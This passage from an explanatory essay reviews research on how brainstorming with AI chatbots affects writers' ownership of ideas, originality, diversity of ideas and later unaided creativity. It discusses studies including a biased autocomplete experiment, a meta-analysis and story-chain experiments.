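This total grows with the number of suggestions. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each of four suggestions scores 0.6, while an idea equally similar to each of nine suggestions scores 0.9. People who had the AI from the start had more time to ask for suggestions and probably asked for more, which may explain part of the gap. Qin and colleagues got a similar result when they compared meanings instead of words, but they otherwise calculated the score the same way.

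The comments explain the questionnaire results better than the overlap score does. One participant who had the AI from the start wrote that its speed "makes me feel like there is no point in putting in the thought". This closely resembles the free riding that psychologists found in brainstorming groups. On average, people who started with the AI were less confident in their own creativity after the task than before it, while the confidence of those who started alone stayed about the same.

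Another participant in the AI-first group found the AI's ideas excellent and "similar to ideas I was already thinking of". That could be true, since the health risks of being sleepy all day are easy to guess. But this person read the AI's list before writing anything down, so nobody can check which ideas they already had. That is probably the best reason for a writer who cares which ideas are hers to make notes before opening the chatbot.

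The worry behind this experiment is fixation, in which seeing other people's ideas can narrow a brainstormer's thinking. To test for it, researchers typically show some people an example or other people's ideas while they work on a problem, show others nothing, and compare how many different kinds of solution each group finds. AI-generated ideas can apparently cause fixation too. Qin and colleagues mention an experiment by Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and others in which people who used AI while looking for ideas had fewer and less varied ones than people without it.

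Examples don't always do harm, though. Qin and colleagues also cite work by Chinmay Kulkarni, Steven Dow and Scott Klemmer in which people did better creative work if they saw examples early and often, which is roughly the opposite of the advice to wait. Both results could fit Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe's theory that an idea from outside can set off new associations in memory but can also interrupt a train of thought and make the person lose the next idea. The kind of example also seems to matter. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which analogies from unrelated fields helped people come up with more novel products. On this evidence, the lost-property office should do the repair-shop writer less harm than ten finished essay angles about repair shops.

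Haupt (2026), in *This Simple Rule Can Keep AI From Doing All Your Thinking*, an article in *TIME*, recommends writing down three ideas before asking AI, to avoid fixating on its suggestions. Qin and colleagues also set a minimum of three, but they didn't compare it with one or ten, so their study doesn't show that three is the best number. Their results support the rule more strongly for keeping a sense of ownership than for producing more varied ideas. Whether thinking first helps people work better without the chatbot later is a separate question.

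In Northwestern Engineering's *Getting AI to Think with You*, the design professor Liz Gerber suggests brainstorming with another person first and then bringing in AI as a third partner. A friend's ideas can also cause fixation, but a friend who has seen the repair shop is less likely than a language model to start from what people usually say about repair shops.

The rule is hardest to follow for the people who most want a chatbot's help. Someone who can't think of anything to say about the wall of radios will find it hard to write three ideas first, and may give up. An opening question from the chatbot would be a sensible compromise for her, since it would get her started without giving her anything to copy.

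### Writers who felt in control

The strongest evidence that AI can give writers ideas comes from autocomplete rather than conversational AI. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant built on GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. Whenever the writer paused for a second or two, the assistant suggested the next few words. The researchers had secretly instructed it to favour social media in some sessions and oppose it in others. Right after each session, they replayed it to the writer, stopping at each suggestion to ask what the writer had been thinking.

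Many of the writers began by searching their memories, as theories of writing would predict. One was thinking about friends made during the pandemic, another about friends his wife had lost over politics. When the suggestions appeared, people began asking themselves whether they agreed with them instead of what they thought. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one of them said. "I'm reading the sentence." A suggestion only had to be not wrong for them to agree with it. They then often reworded it or added an example from their own lives, but kept its main point. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

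One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment because the assistant's suggestions "weren't wrong". Another admitted, "I wouldn't have thought of these things like 'misinformation' or 'hate speech' by myself." Two writers disliked the suggestions so much that they argued against them, so even the suggestions they rejected determined their topic.

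Almost all the writers still felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion. One said he hadn't been influenced because he had turned some down. Bhat and colleagues point out that the writers could choose among the ideas they saw but couldn't control which ideas they were shown. The researchers compare this to an old observation that newspapers influence which topics readers think about more than they influence readers' opinions.

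Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is, so Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others on the same question. In 462 of the sessions people wrote without AI, and in the rest they used an assistant that argued for one side. Those with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Reading suggestions evidently took up much of the time they saved on typing.

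Bhat and colleagues sorted both the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high. When they excluded text accepted from the assistant and counted only what people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. This suggests that the assistant's ideas also got into the writers' own sentences.

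The association between the suggestions and the text doesn't prove that the suggestions influenced the writers. Autocomplete responds to what is already on the page, so someone who starts writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Some of the association must come from the writing influencing the suggestions, and Bhat and colleagues say that their work isn't strictly causal. The comparison between the groups is more convincing, because the experiment determined which assistant each person had. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and isolation, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and family. People without AI covered a wider range of topics than either group.

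The assistant's influence may continue after the essay is finished. Jakesch and his colleagues found that writers' own opinions, as reported afterwards, shifted towards the assistant's side. Bhat and colleagues suggest that this happens because people are more easily persuaded by arguments they have elaborated themselves. If they are right, putting a suggestion into one's own words and adding a personal example, as writers are often advised to do, makes the suggestion feel like one's own but may also make the writer more likely to believe it.

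It is uncertain how much of this applies to brainstorming in a chat. The assistant was old and deliberately biased, and its design made it very hard to ignore. A chatbot runs in a separate window and replies only when the writer sends a message, so it doesn't interrupt a half-finished sentence. She can also ask for ten angles and compare them instead of getting a single default. Bhat and colleagues expect the persuasive effects to depend on the assistant having an opinion, and they leave chat-based planning to future research.

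Even a chatbot with no political slant has to put something at the top of the list, and a suggestion invites the test these writers applied, which is whether they agree with it. The woman with the repair shop crossed out eight angles and kept the one she agreed with. She would say that she chose it freely, and she did, but only from the ten angles on the list.

### Whether it matters where an idea came from

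Some writers would reply that none of this is a problem, because people get ideas from friends, editors and books all the time, and readers care whether an essay is good. Tim O'Reilly, who runs a technology publishing company, made a strong version of this argument in August 2026. He thinks AI is a medium, like paint or photography, and that asking whether the ideas came from the writer or the machine is like asking whether a photograph came from the photographer or the camera.

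O'Reilly is responding to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who has argued that art results from making many choices. Chiang estimates that a writer makes about ten thousand choices in a ten-thousand-word story, while a person who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. O'Reilly agrees that good work takes many choices but rejects the arithmetic. He points out that a photographer makes far fewer decisions than a painter and can still make art, and that a short prompt may draw on a lifetime of reading and thinking. He considers both Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah" and Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" masterpieces, though Cohen spent years reworking his song and Dylan claimed to have written his in ten minutes.

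O'Reilly also answers Siegler, who had compared writing with AI to having a robot run a marathon for you. He prefers to compare it to riding an electric bicycle, which helps while the rider pedals, but he concedes that the bicycle can also run without pedalling. He has no patience with people who send him unedited AI text, though he says he judges "the output, not the means used to produce it."

The comparison with photography is weak, at least for brainstorming, because a camera doesn't propose a subject. O'Reilly says he wrote the essay by giving Claude a 300-word prompt, getting back a 660-word draft that mostly restated it, and expanding this to about 3,000 words. He thinks 40 or 50 of those words, less than 2%, are Claude's. But a word count is a poor measure of whose ideas are in a text. Claude also told him he ought to engage with Chiang, whose article he had read and forgotten, and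 a large part of the finished essay is an argument with Chiang.

This example doesn't show that O'Reilly did anything wrong. He went back to the article, thought about it, and wrote to Chiang, who replied. A good editor might have made the same suggestion. He says he probably spent more time on the essay than he would have without AI.

Downes (2026), in *Writing with AI*, discusses a quotation that Claude supplied, which the painter Paul Delaroche supposedly said when he learned of the first photographs: "From today, painting is dead." O'Reilly had never heard of Delaroche. Downes, who writes about online learning, says that when he cites someone, it is usually because he has read them and made the connection himself. He accepts that AI may be a medium, but thinks writing done with it differs in kind from writing done without it, as a photograph differs from a painting. O'Reilly checked the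 quotation and read a little about the period, but Downes doubts that this is enough for us to know what O'Reilly meant by using it.

Downes is a little hard on O'Reilly, who tells his readers that the line is probably apocryphal and that Delaroche in fact praised photography as a service to the arts. He evidently learned something from checking. Plenty of scholars also cite things they found in somebody else's footnotes. But the objection still holds if it is about understanding. A writer who finds a reference in her own reading usually knows what surrounds it and why it struck her, whereas if a chatbot gives it to her, she has to find that out afterwards, and nothing forces her to. Similarly, an idea can come from anywhere, provided the writer then works on it enough to answer questions about it.

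How much an idea's origin matters also depends on what the text claims. If the woman writes that the shop's customers pay for repairs out of guilt, she can ask some of them, and if it turns out to be true, it hardly matters that a chatbot suggested it first. If she writes that guilt is the reason she never fetched her father's watch, readers will assume the explanation came from her own memory. A chatbot could have suggested it with no information about her father, and she might well have agreed.

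## Effects on originality and on the variety of ideas

Several experiments have found that AI tends to improve people's individual work while making it more like other people's. A writer who gets a better subject from a chatbot than she would have found alone has gained something, wherever the idea came from. But an editor who receives forty essays on that subject may value each one less, even if the subject is good.

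### Three writers and one model

Originality can rise while variety across writers falls, because a text can be unusual and still resemble the other writers' texts.

Suppose three writers, A, B and C, each write an essay about the wall of uncollected radios. Without help, A and B complain about throwaway culture, and C writes about a clock her uncle never went back for. Then all three ask the same model for angles, and all three choose guilt. The figures below are invented. Distances are semantic, so two texts with the same meaning have a distance of 0.

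| | Without the model | With the model |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Readers' ratings of A, B and C (1–7) | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 5, 6 |
| Distance of A, B and C from the usual essay | 0.20, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 |
| Distance between A and B | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Distance between A and C | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Distance between B and C | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Average distance between writers | 0.50 | 0.20 |

All three essays are now less like the usual one, and readers like them better. But the writers all made the same kind of change, so their essays are now similar to each other. C's essay became slightly more original when she gave up her uncle's clock, but anyone who has to read all three essays is worse off for the change.

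Someone who reads only one piece written with AI won't notice that it resembles the others, and no individual writer has a reason to switch to a less common idea. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which people each do what is best for themselves and everyone loses something they share. The paper cites an analysis of over 41 million research papers in which AI tools made individual scientists more productive but narrowed the range of topics that science as a whole explored.

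### How researchers measure variety

The last row of the table is the most common measure of collective diversity. For *n* texts, with a distance *d*ᵢⱼ between texts *i* and *j*, it is

*D* = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ *d*ᵢⱼ

where the sum covers every pair once. Another method, which Maier and colleagues used, compares each text with the average of the others. A third joins all the texts with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and takes the average length of a link. For the three writers, that gives (0.40 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.475 without the model and (0.15 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.175 with it.

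Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, illustrate similarity between ideas with three products for students. An adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser are similar because both are stands that make reading more comfortable. A strap for attaching a water bottle to a backpack is very different from both.

The distances come from embeddings, which reflect wording as well as meaning. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people used different words to suggest eating more fruit, and their ideas got a similarity score of only 0.37. A model's suggestions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, even though they are different products, because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Since people vary their wording more than a model does, embeddings can exaggerate how much more varied people's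 ideas are.

To test whether wording explained the gap in diversity between human and AI ideas, Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rewrite all the ideas in similar language. Between 80% and 90% of the gap remained. Wording therefore probably accounts for some of the sameness in these studies, but not most of it, at least for short product descriptions.

### Why one model gives many people the same idea

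Deng and colleagues start from the fact that each person knows only a small and distinctive part of what humanity knows, which leads people to different ideas. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product may propose a hiking app that plans routes around bird migration, while a software engineer who prefers sitting may turn exercise into a game.

A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, but training merges that writing into a single set of probabilities, and later training on people's ratings merges the raters' tastes as well. Forty writers who each open a new chat with the same model are therefore drawing on the same source. Lennart Meincke, a researcher at the Wharton business school, explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* that the ideas overlap because "they all come from the same underlying distribution".

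One psychological test asks people to list ten words that are as different from one another as possible. According to Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn't Always Have the Answer* (2026), the management professor Brian Uzzi looked at hundreds of thousands of chatbot answers to this test and found that they mostly drew on about 850 words. The chatbot's average score almost exactly matched his students', so the narrow range of words became apparent only when he put many lists together.

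Some of the sameness may also come from users, since Meincke and two colleagues noticed that people often typed similar prompts. A chatbot can also get stuck on one kind of idea within a conversation, because what it has already written influences what comes next. Deng and colleagues describe a list of fitness products in which an early device with progress tracking leads to one device with sensors after another. For the same reason, the ten angles our writer requested may be less varied than they look.

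Search engines had a similar effect before chatbots existed. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* reanalyses an experiment in which some people could use Google while thinking of uses for everyday objects. The researchers pooled people's answers to form imaginary groups of up to 40. In all 20 analyses, as the groups got larger, those without Google came to have more distinct uses than those with it. Looking things up in the same place is enough to make people's ideas overlap, though people using a search engine still choose among pages by different authors.

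### Early experiments and a dispute

In a 2024 study, Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories resembled one another more, according to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). In another 2024 study, Barrett Anderson, Jash Hemant Shah and Max Kreminski found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had ideas more similar to those of other users.

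In 2024, Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung reported six randomised experiments on everyday creative problems, which led to a dispute in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. One problem, according to Pett's *ChatGPT's Creative Side* (2025), was choosing a present for a teenage niece. Some participants could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, while others could search the web or had no help. Raters judged the answers written with ChatGPT to be 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same main results.

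In 2025, Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalyzed the data from five of these experiments, comparing the answers with one another. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared overlapping concepts, and that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea in the comparison group was unique. People in that group could search the web, according to Axios' *Study* (2025). ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent evidence, since they all come from the same five experiments, but they show that the finding doesn't depend on one way of measuring similarity.

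Lee and Chung replied in the same journal. According to Terwiesch and colleagues, who include all three critics, Lee and Chung argued that the tasks concerned everyday life and were meant to assess individual creativity, not the diversity of a group's ideas. They also called for more research into when AI reduces diversity.

Both sides could be right, since they measured different things. Someone choosing a present for her niece has no reason to care whether a stranger is buying the same one, but if she were entering a competition to invent a toy, it would matter a great deal that eight other entrants had also submitted a Build-a-Breeze Castle. Brainstorming for writing can resemble either case. Nobody minds if speeches at two different weddings share a joke, but a teacher marking thirty essays or an editor choosing one for a magazine will notice repetition.

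### How large the two effects are

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

where *M*₁ is the average with AI, *M*₂ is the average without it, *s* is the standard deviation and *J* is a correction, slightly below 1, for small samples.

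People working with AI produced more creative work than people working alone, with an effect size (*g*) of 0.27. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical piece of work made with AI would beat about 61% of the work made without it. The effect size comes from 12 studies with 2,798 people, and it is shaky because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.53, and removing any one of certain studies makes the interval include zero. AI models working alone did about as well as people.

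The effect on diversity was much larger and in the other direction, with a *g* of −0.86. By the same reasoning, the typical idea developed with AI would be less distinctive than about 80% of the ideas people had alone. Leaving out any one result still gave an estimate between −0.66 and −0.95.

However, that figure combines only six results from four studies, with 1,017 people in total, and the literature search ended in May 2025. Two of the six results come from Doshi and Hauser, so the meta-analysis partly repeats their evidence. Another of the four studies appears to compare people's stories with stories that models wrote alone, not with stories people wrote with AI. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but −0.86 is only a rough estimate of its size.

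Holzner and colleagues also estimated that AI improved people's work by 0.74 for product ideas but only 0.05 for creative writing, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.51. If that is accurate, using AI may be worse for a novelist than for an inventor, since she would lose variety without getting a better story. The interval is too wide to be sure, and Doshi and Hauser did find a gain in creative writing.

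### Where in the process a person makes a difference

All these studies treat AI as something a person either has or lacks. Li and colleagues asked the more useful question of which part of the work a human should do if a machine does the rest.

The researchers divided the writing of a short story into six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different contributor handled each stage, seeing the prompt and what the previous contributor had produced. Every contributor had to make the story as creative as possible. The researchers used four prompts and aimed for 24 chains of contributors in each of six conditions. In one condition, people did everything, and in another, GPT-4 Turbo did everything. In the other four, people did only one type of task (planning, drafting, reviewing or revising), and the model did the rest.

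In all, 333 people contributed to the chains, which produced 427 usable stories. Li and colleagues excluded another 40, mostly because they suspected people of using AI when they weren't supposed to. One clue was that different participants kept submitting a story about a dragon and a world without pain.

A separate group of 227 people rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 7. Stories written entirely by AI averaged 5.10, and those written entirely by people averaged 4.35. Li and colleagues also measured diversity by comparing each story with others from the same prompt and condition. The human stories scored 0.53 and the AI stories 0.19. Two AI chains that started from the same prompt both produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. From that prompt, one human chain produced a cheerful story about an AI waking up, and another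 produced a story about scientists who dread that happening.

People and the model also revised differently. The people often dropped parts of a story or gave them a different purpose. One reviser removed an ending in which the heroine seems to fall off a cliff and had another character catch her. The model mostly reworded what was there or added detail, as when it expanded a one-clause killing into a scene with a courtyard and masked conspirators.

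Adding a person at a single stage had very different effects depending on the stage:

| The person's task | Diversity of the final stories |
|:---|:---|
| Revising | 0.401 |
| Planning | 0.358 |
| Drafting | 0.278 |
| Reviewing | 0.214 |

One sentence in the paper attributes the 0.401 figure to reviewing, evidently by mistake. People who only gave the model feedback made no detectable difference to variety. Revisers added the most variety, probably because no model rewrote their work afterwards, but their stories had the lowest average creativity score, at 4.54. Planning recovered roughly half of the variety that the all-AI stories lost compared with the all-human ones.

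Li and colleagues conclude that human planning kept creativity at the AI's level, but their statistics are less decisive. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the stories with human planning did not differ reliably from either the all-AI or the all-human stories. With only about 24 chains per condition, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Only the stories with human reviewers were clearly more creative than the all-human ones.

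Li and colleagues also worked out which role is best for someone who cares about both qualities. They put creativity and diversity on a common scale, *Z*, and gave diversity a weight *u* between 0 and 1:

*U* = *u* *Z*(diversity) + (1 − *u*) *Z*(creativity)

Reviewing was the best choice when *u* was below about 0.2, planning when it was between 0.2 and 0.5, and revising when it was above 0.5. Drafting was never the best choice, although people enjoyed it more than reviewing.

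### What follows for handing over ideation

The comparison between planning and drafting matters most for brainstorming. Someone who drafts a story from an AI's plan leaves the AI to come up with many of the ideas but writes the prose, while someone who plans a story for an AI to write does the reverse. The first drafts from the two groups were about equally varied, and both were much more varied than those the AI produced alone. The groups differed only once the model revised the drafts. After two rounds of revision, the stories that people had planned kept more of their variety than the stories that people had drafted.

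So when an AI rewrites a draft, it keeps more of the writer's idea than of her sentences. A writer who intends to let a chatbot polish her essay should be especially careful to choose the subject herself. If she starts from the chatbot's plan but then writes without it, the experiment gives her less reason to worry, because people who drafted from an AI's plan still added a good deal of their own. But Li and colleagues suspect that the plan held these writers back.

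This is in some tension with the view that thinking happens in the writing. Bakker lets AI help him before he writes but doesn't let it write the prose. That may protect his thinking, but if he also wants to avoid sounding like everyone else, he might do better to keep AI out of the earlier stage. A writer who wants both has to do at least part of each stage without AI.

The experiment has several limits. The all-human stories passed through six strangers, each paid $3.25 and given at most 20 minutes, so their lower ratings are weak evidence of what a single careful author can do. The writers and raters were amateurs, and Li and colleagues mention earlier work in which experts' stories still beat AI's. Real writers also move back and forth between planning and drafting. Nobody in the experiment talked to the chatbot about their plan, so we can't tell from it whether being interviewed by a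 chatbot that only asks questions would preserve the variety that came from planning alone. The two experiments by Maier and colleagues gave conflicting results on how well questions protect diversity.

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and Li and colleagues ran it with settings that limited its randomness. When they reran the all-AI chains with more randomness, and again with a different persona for each contributor, the stories became more varied, but still less varied than people's.

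### Better products, fewer kinds of product

Terwiesch and colleagues made a similar comparison of ideas alone. They used 200 product ideas that MBA students had suggested in 2021, before ChatGPT, each for something college students might buy for under $50. GPT-4 generated another 200, half of them from prompts that included examples of good ideas. College-age Americans then said how likely they would be to buy each product.

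The students' ideas scored 40% on average, compared with 46% for GPT-4's, or 49% when it was given examples. Of the 40 best ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. A second panel rated GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel than the students'. GPT-4's ideas were also much more similar to one another, with an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas.

Someone who needs one good product idea would evidently do well to ask GPT-4. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that the further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less people wanted to buy the product. Students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above the middle on both novelty and appeal. GPT-4's other ideas tended to be appealing but familiar, while the students' tended to be novel but unappealing.

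The result suggests that much of the variety that AI removes consists of bad ideas, though it may apply less to essays than to desk organisers, because a reader may value strangeness more than a shopper does. Losing variety matters most when somebody will sort through many ideas and keep the unusual one that works.

### Who gains

The gain averaged 0.27 but varied widely between groups. In Holzner and colleagues' analysis, members of the public improved by 0.65 with AI, while academic and business participants didn't improve detectably. They cite Doshi and Hauser in suggesting that AI may make up for weaker creative ability. An experienced essayist could therefore gain very little from AI and lose some of her distinctiveness.

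A field experiment at a Chinese technology consulting firm suggests that working habits matter too. Shuhua Sun and four co-authors randomly assigned 250 employees either to receive ChatGPT accounts and examples of how to use them or to work without AI. Supervisors who didn't know about the experiment rated the employees' creativity. Outside reviewers also scored everyone's answers to a question about protecting privacy in the digital workplace.

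According to MIT Sloan's *Does generative AI actually enhance creativity in the workplace?* (2025), ChatGPT made people more creative if they planned their work, monitored their progress and changed their approach when it wasn't working, but had little or no effect on everyone else. Psychologists call these habits metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In brainstorming, it might mean noticing after ten minutes that every opening has been about guilt, and asking whether that theme is interesting or was just the first one suggested.

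The experiment assigned ChatGPT at random but not the habits, which employees reported themselves at the end by rating statements such as "I kept track of how effective my approach was." People whose week had gone well may have remembered being more methodical. Rice University's *AI tools aren't a creativity machine on their own, Rice expert says* describes only the ChatGPT group as taking this survey. If so, it is hard to rule out that methodical people were more creative with or without ChatGPT. MIT Sloan adds that employers can teach these habits, which may be true, but teaching them wasn't part of the experiment.

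Uzzi's classes suggest what happens without such monitoring. Students spent about four minutes writing their own lists of ten words. When they could edit a chatbot's list instead, most stopped after a minute and changed little, even though they knew the chatbot was no better at the task than they were. They did far better after asking it how to approach the task. It advised them to choose ten broad categories, such as science and art, and then one word from each. This was a classroom exercise, not a controlled trial, but the difference makes sense because students who share a method still choose their own words.

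### What the measures miss in an essay or a novel

Semantic distance reduces each text to one list of numbers, which may be good enough for a seventy-word description of a laptop stand. With essays, it might rate two pieces about guilt as similar even though one is about a father's watch, the other is about a landlord's toaster, and no reader would confuse them. It might also rate two essays on unrelated subjects as very different even though both begin with an object, move to a memory and end with a lesson.

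A draft can also score as more distinct because it is off topic. One human draft in the story chains ignored its prompt about an artificial mind and described a young man sleeping on a bench, which would have made it stand out from the rest. Raters gave it 3.75 for creativity. The next reviser kept the scene but made it the AI's first experience of having a body. This brought the story closer to the others, and its rating rose to 5.75.

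The stories in Li and colleagues' study ran to a few hundred words, and raters could move on from each one after 45 seconds. Much of what distinguishes one novel from another builds up over hundreds of pages, in the narrator's voice or in what the author leaves out, and none of these experiments tried to measure it. They also gave everyone the same task, whereas novelists choose their own subjects, so their ideas differ more from the start. The results apply more directly to students answering the same essay question or columnists writing about the same speech.

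Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, used human judges and three automatic methods to compare the narratives of stories from a Reddit writing forum with those of stories by ten models. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The most advanced models in particular converged on a generic narrative that resembled individual human stories fairly well, but their stories lacked the variety found across human authors.

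### Newer models and requests for variety

Newer models seemed to produce more varied ideas on some tasks, but progress wasn't steady. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked various models for a hundred product ideas at a time, diversity rose from 0.585 for the original GPT-4 to 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo, close to the students' 0.773. The later o3-mini, however, scored only 0.495 and repeatedly suggested desk organisers.

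A list of a hundred ideas from one session is also a poor guide to how varied the ideas would be if a hundred writers each asked separately, because a model can avoid repeating what is already on the list. When Terwiesch and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o for a single idea in each of many separate sessions, diversity fell from 0.679 to 0.452. The lower figure is more relevant to people who never see each other's chats, although real users would at least word their requests differently.

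Asking a model for something different has mixed results. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, adds little variety before the text stops making sense. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that neither raising the temperature nor telling models what to avoid made the models' stories much less alike. When Terwiesch and colleagues had a model make each of its ideas bolder, twice, the ideas became less varied, and the model added a scent to many of them.

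Giving each session a different starting point works better. When Terwiesch and colleagues assigned random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, GPT-4o's diversity score rose to 0.757. Combining ideas from four companies' models gave 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students' score. Asking the model for a new solution to a problem that a student had identified gave 0.739.

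Deng and colleagues combined two techniques. They gave each session an ordinary persona, because they expected famous innovators such as Steve Jobs to lead the model to similar ideas. They also had the model draft short titles, revise them to be more different from each other, and only then write out the ideas. Together, these techniques produced a wider variety of ideas for fitness products than people did. Deng and colleagues replicated their GPT-4o results with two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that sameness isn't a permanent feature of the technology, at least for product ideas.

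But someone had to assign the personas. A company can do that across a thousand sessions, while forty writers who have never met can't. Each writer does have experiences that the others don't, though. If our writer tells the model about her father's watch before asking for angles, Deng and colleagues' reasoning implies that she should get ideas the other thirty-nine don't. She may also struggle to move the model on from watches, since the same study found that personas made fixation worse.

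## What writers can do afterwards without the chatbot

In most of the experiments so far, researchers judged work that people did with a model's help, which can't show what the same people could do alone the next day. If a chatbot sharpens a writer's thinking, she should later do at least as well without it as if she had never used it. To test this, researchers take the chatbot away and set another task. How well people do on that task is their unaided performance.

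People usually do worse once the chatbot is gone, which is not worrying in itself. O'Reilly compared writing with AI to riding an electric bicycle, and anyone who switches from one to an ordinary bicycle slows down. It would be worrying if they were then slower than someone who had always ridden an ordinary bicycle. The useful comparison is therefore between former chatbot users and people who never had one, with both working alone.

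### Own ideas first, ChatGPT second

The most encouraging result comes from *Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026), which gave 196 university students two creative tasks. For the first, improving a product, one group worked alone, another used ChatGPT however they liked, and a third had to think of their own ideas before using ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. For the second, everyone had to invent a product without ChatGPT.

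On the first task, the free users produced the most creative solutions, and the think-first group gained nothing from ChatGPT. On the second, the think-first group did best, so a teacher who saw only the first results would have recommended the wrong method. The free users did about as well on the second task as the students who had never had ChatGPT.

Free use of ChatGPT did no detectable damage here. Those students lost the advantage it had given them and ended up roughly where they would have been without it.

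Wong and Qiu also examined how the students had used ChatGPT. The free users most often just told it to produce solutions. The think-first students more often used it to improve ideas they already had, and this difference helped explain their later lead in originality over the free users. That part of the evidence is correlational, so the students who worked hardest on their ideas with ChatGPT may have been keener to begin with.

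Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that make practice harder but help people remember more in the long run. In an article on ChatGPT and learning, Barcaui includes having to generate material oneself as one of these difficulties. This could explain why the think-first students overtook the free users, who mostly left the generating to ChatGPT. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the students without ChatGPT had to generate everything themselves and did worse on the second task than the think-first group.

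The think-first students may have learned something from seeing ChatGPT develop and criticise their ideas. Or they may have learned a procedure (find some ideas, improve them, then evaluate them) and reused it on the second task, in which case a one-page handout could have taught them the same thing. A fourth group that followed the same steps without ChatGPT would have shown which explanation is right.

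Qin and colleagues' experiment supported writing down one's own ideas first mainly because this preserves a sense of ownership. Wong and Qiu add a second reason, but it rests on a single later task, inventing a product, which is not much like finding the subject of an essay.

### A week with ChatGPT and a month without

An earlier study, *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), followed fewer people for longer. For a week, 61 college students did two creative tasks a day. One was to list unusual uses for an everyday object in three minutes, and the other was to come up with new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked alone on days 1 and 7. From day 2 to day 6, a randomly chosen half used ChatGPT (GPT-4). A month later, all of them listed uses for a sponge without help.

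Two raters scored every use for novelty, and each student's score was the total for the whole list:

| | Never had ChatGPT | Had ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Day 1 (nobody has it) | 7.50 | 8.78 |
| Day 6 (half have it) | 14.80 | 39.84 |
| Day 7 (nobody has it) | 13.02 | 17.60 |

The objects changed during the week, so comparisons between days mean little. Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run", but these scores don't support that. The former users' scores fell a long way from day 6 to day 7 but were still slightly higher than those of the students who had never had ChatGPT. The day 7 difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

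Two tables seem to disagree about the sponge task. In one, the students who had always worked alone scored 2.40 for novelty and the former ChatGPT users scored 2.56, which is hardly a difference. In the other, the former users lead by 3.69 points, which is statistically significant. The tables agree if the first shows the average per idea and the second the total per student. In that case, the former users listed about five uses for a sponge and the others about four, with each use about equally novel. The scores for the number of different kinds of use (5.39 for the former users and 4.27 for the others) fit this reading. If it is right, a week with ChatGPT left people slightly more productive a month later, although the paper reports no difference.

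The finding about sameness is more worrying. On day 1, answers within each group were about equally similar, at 0.35 and 0.36 on a measure where 1 means the same meaning. A month later, the former users' answers were more alike (0.39) than the other group's (0.33). The gap is small, and if the former users did write longer lists, their lists may have overlapped more just because they included more of the obvious uses.

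### Hints that got in the way

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) tested 1,100 people and found that a chatbot that coached them left them, if anything, worse off afterwards than one that handed over answers.

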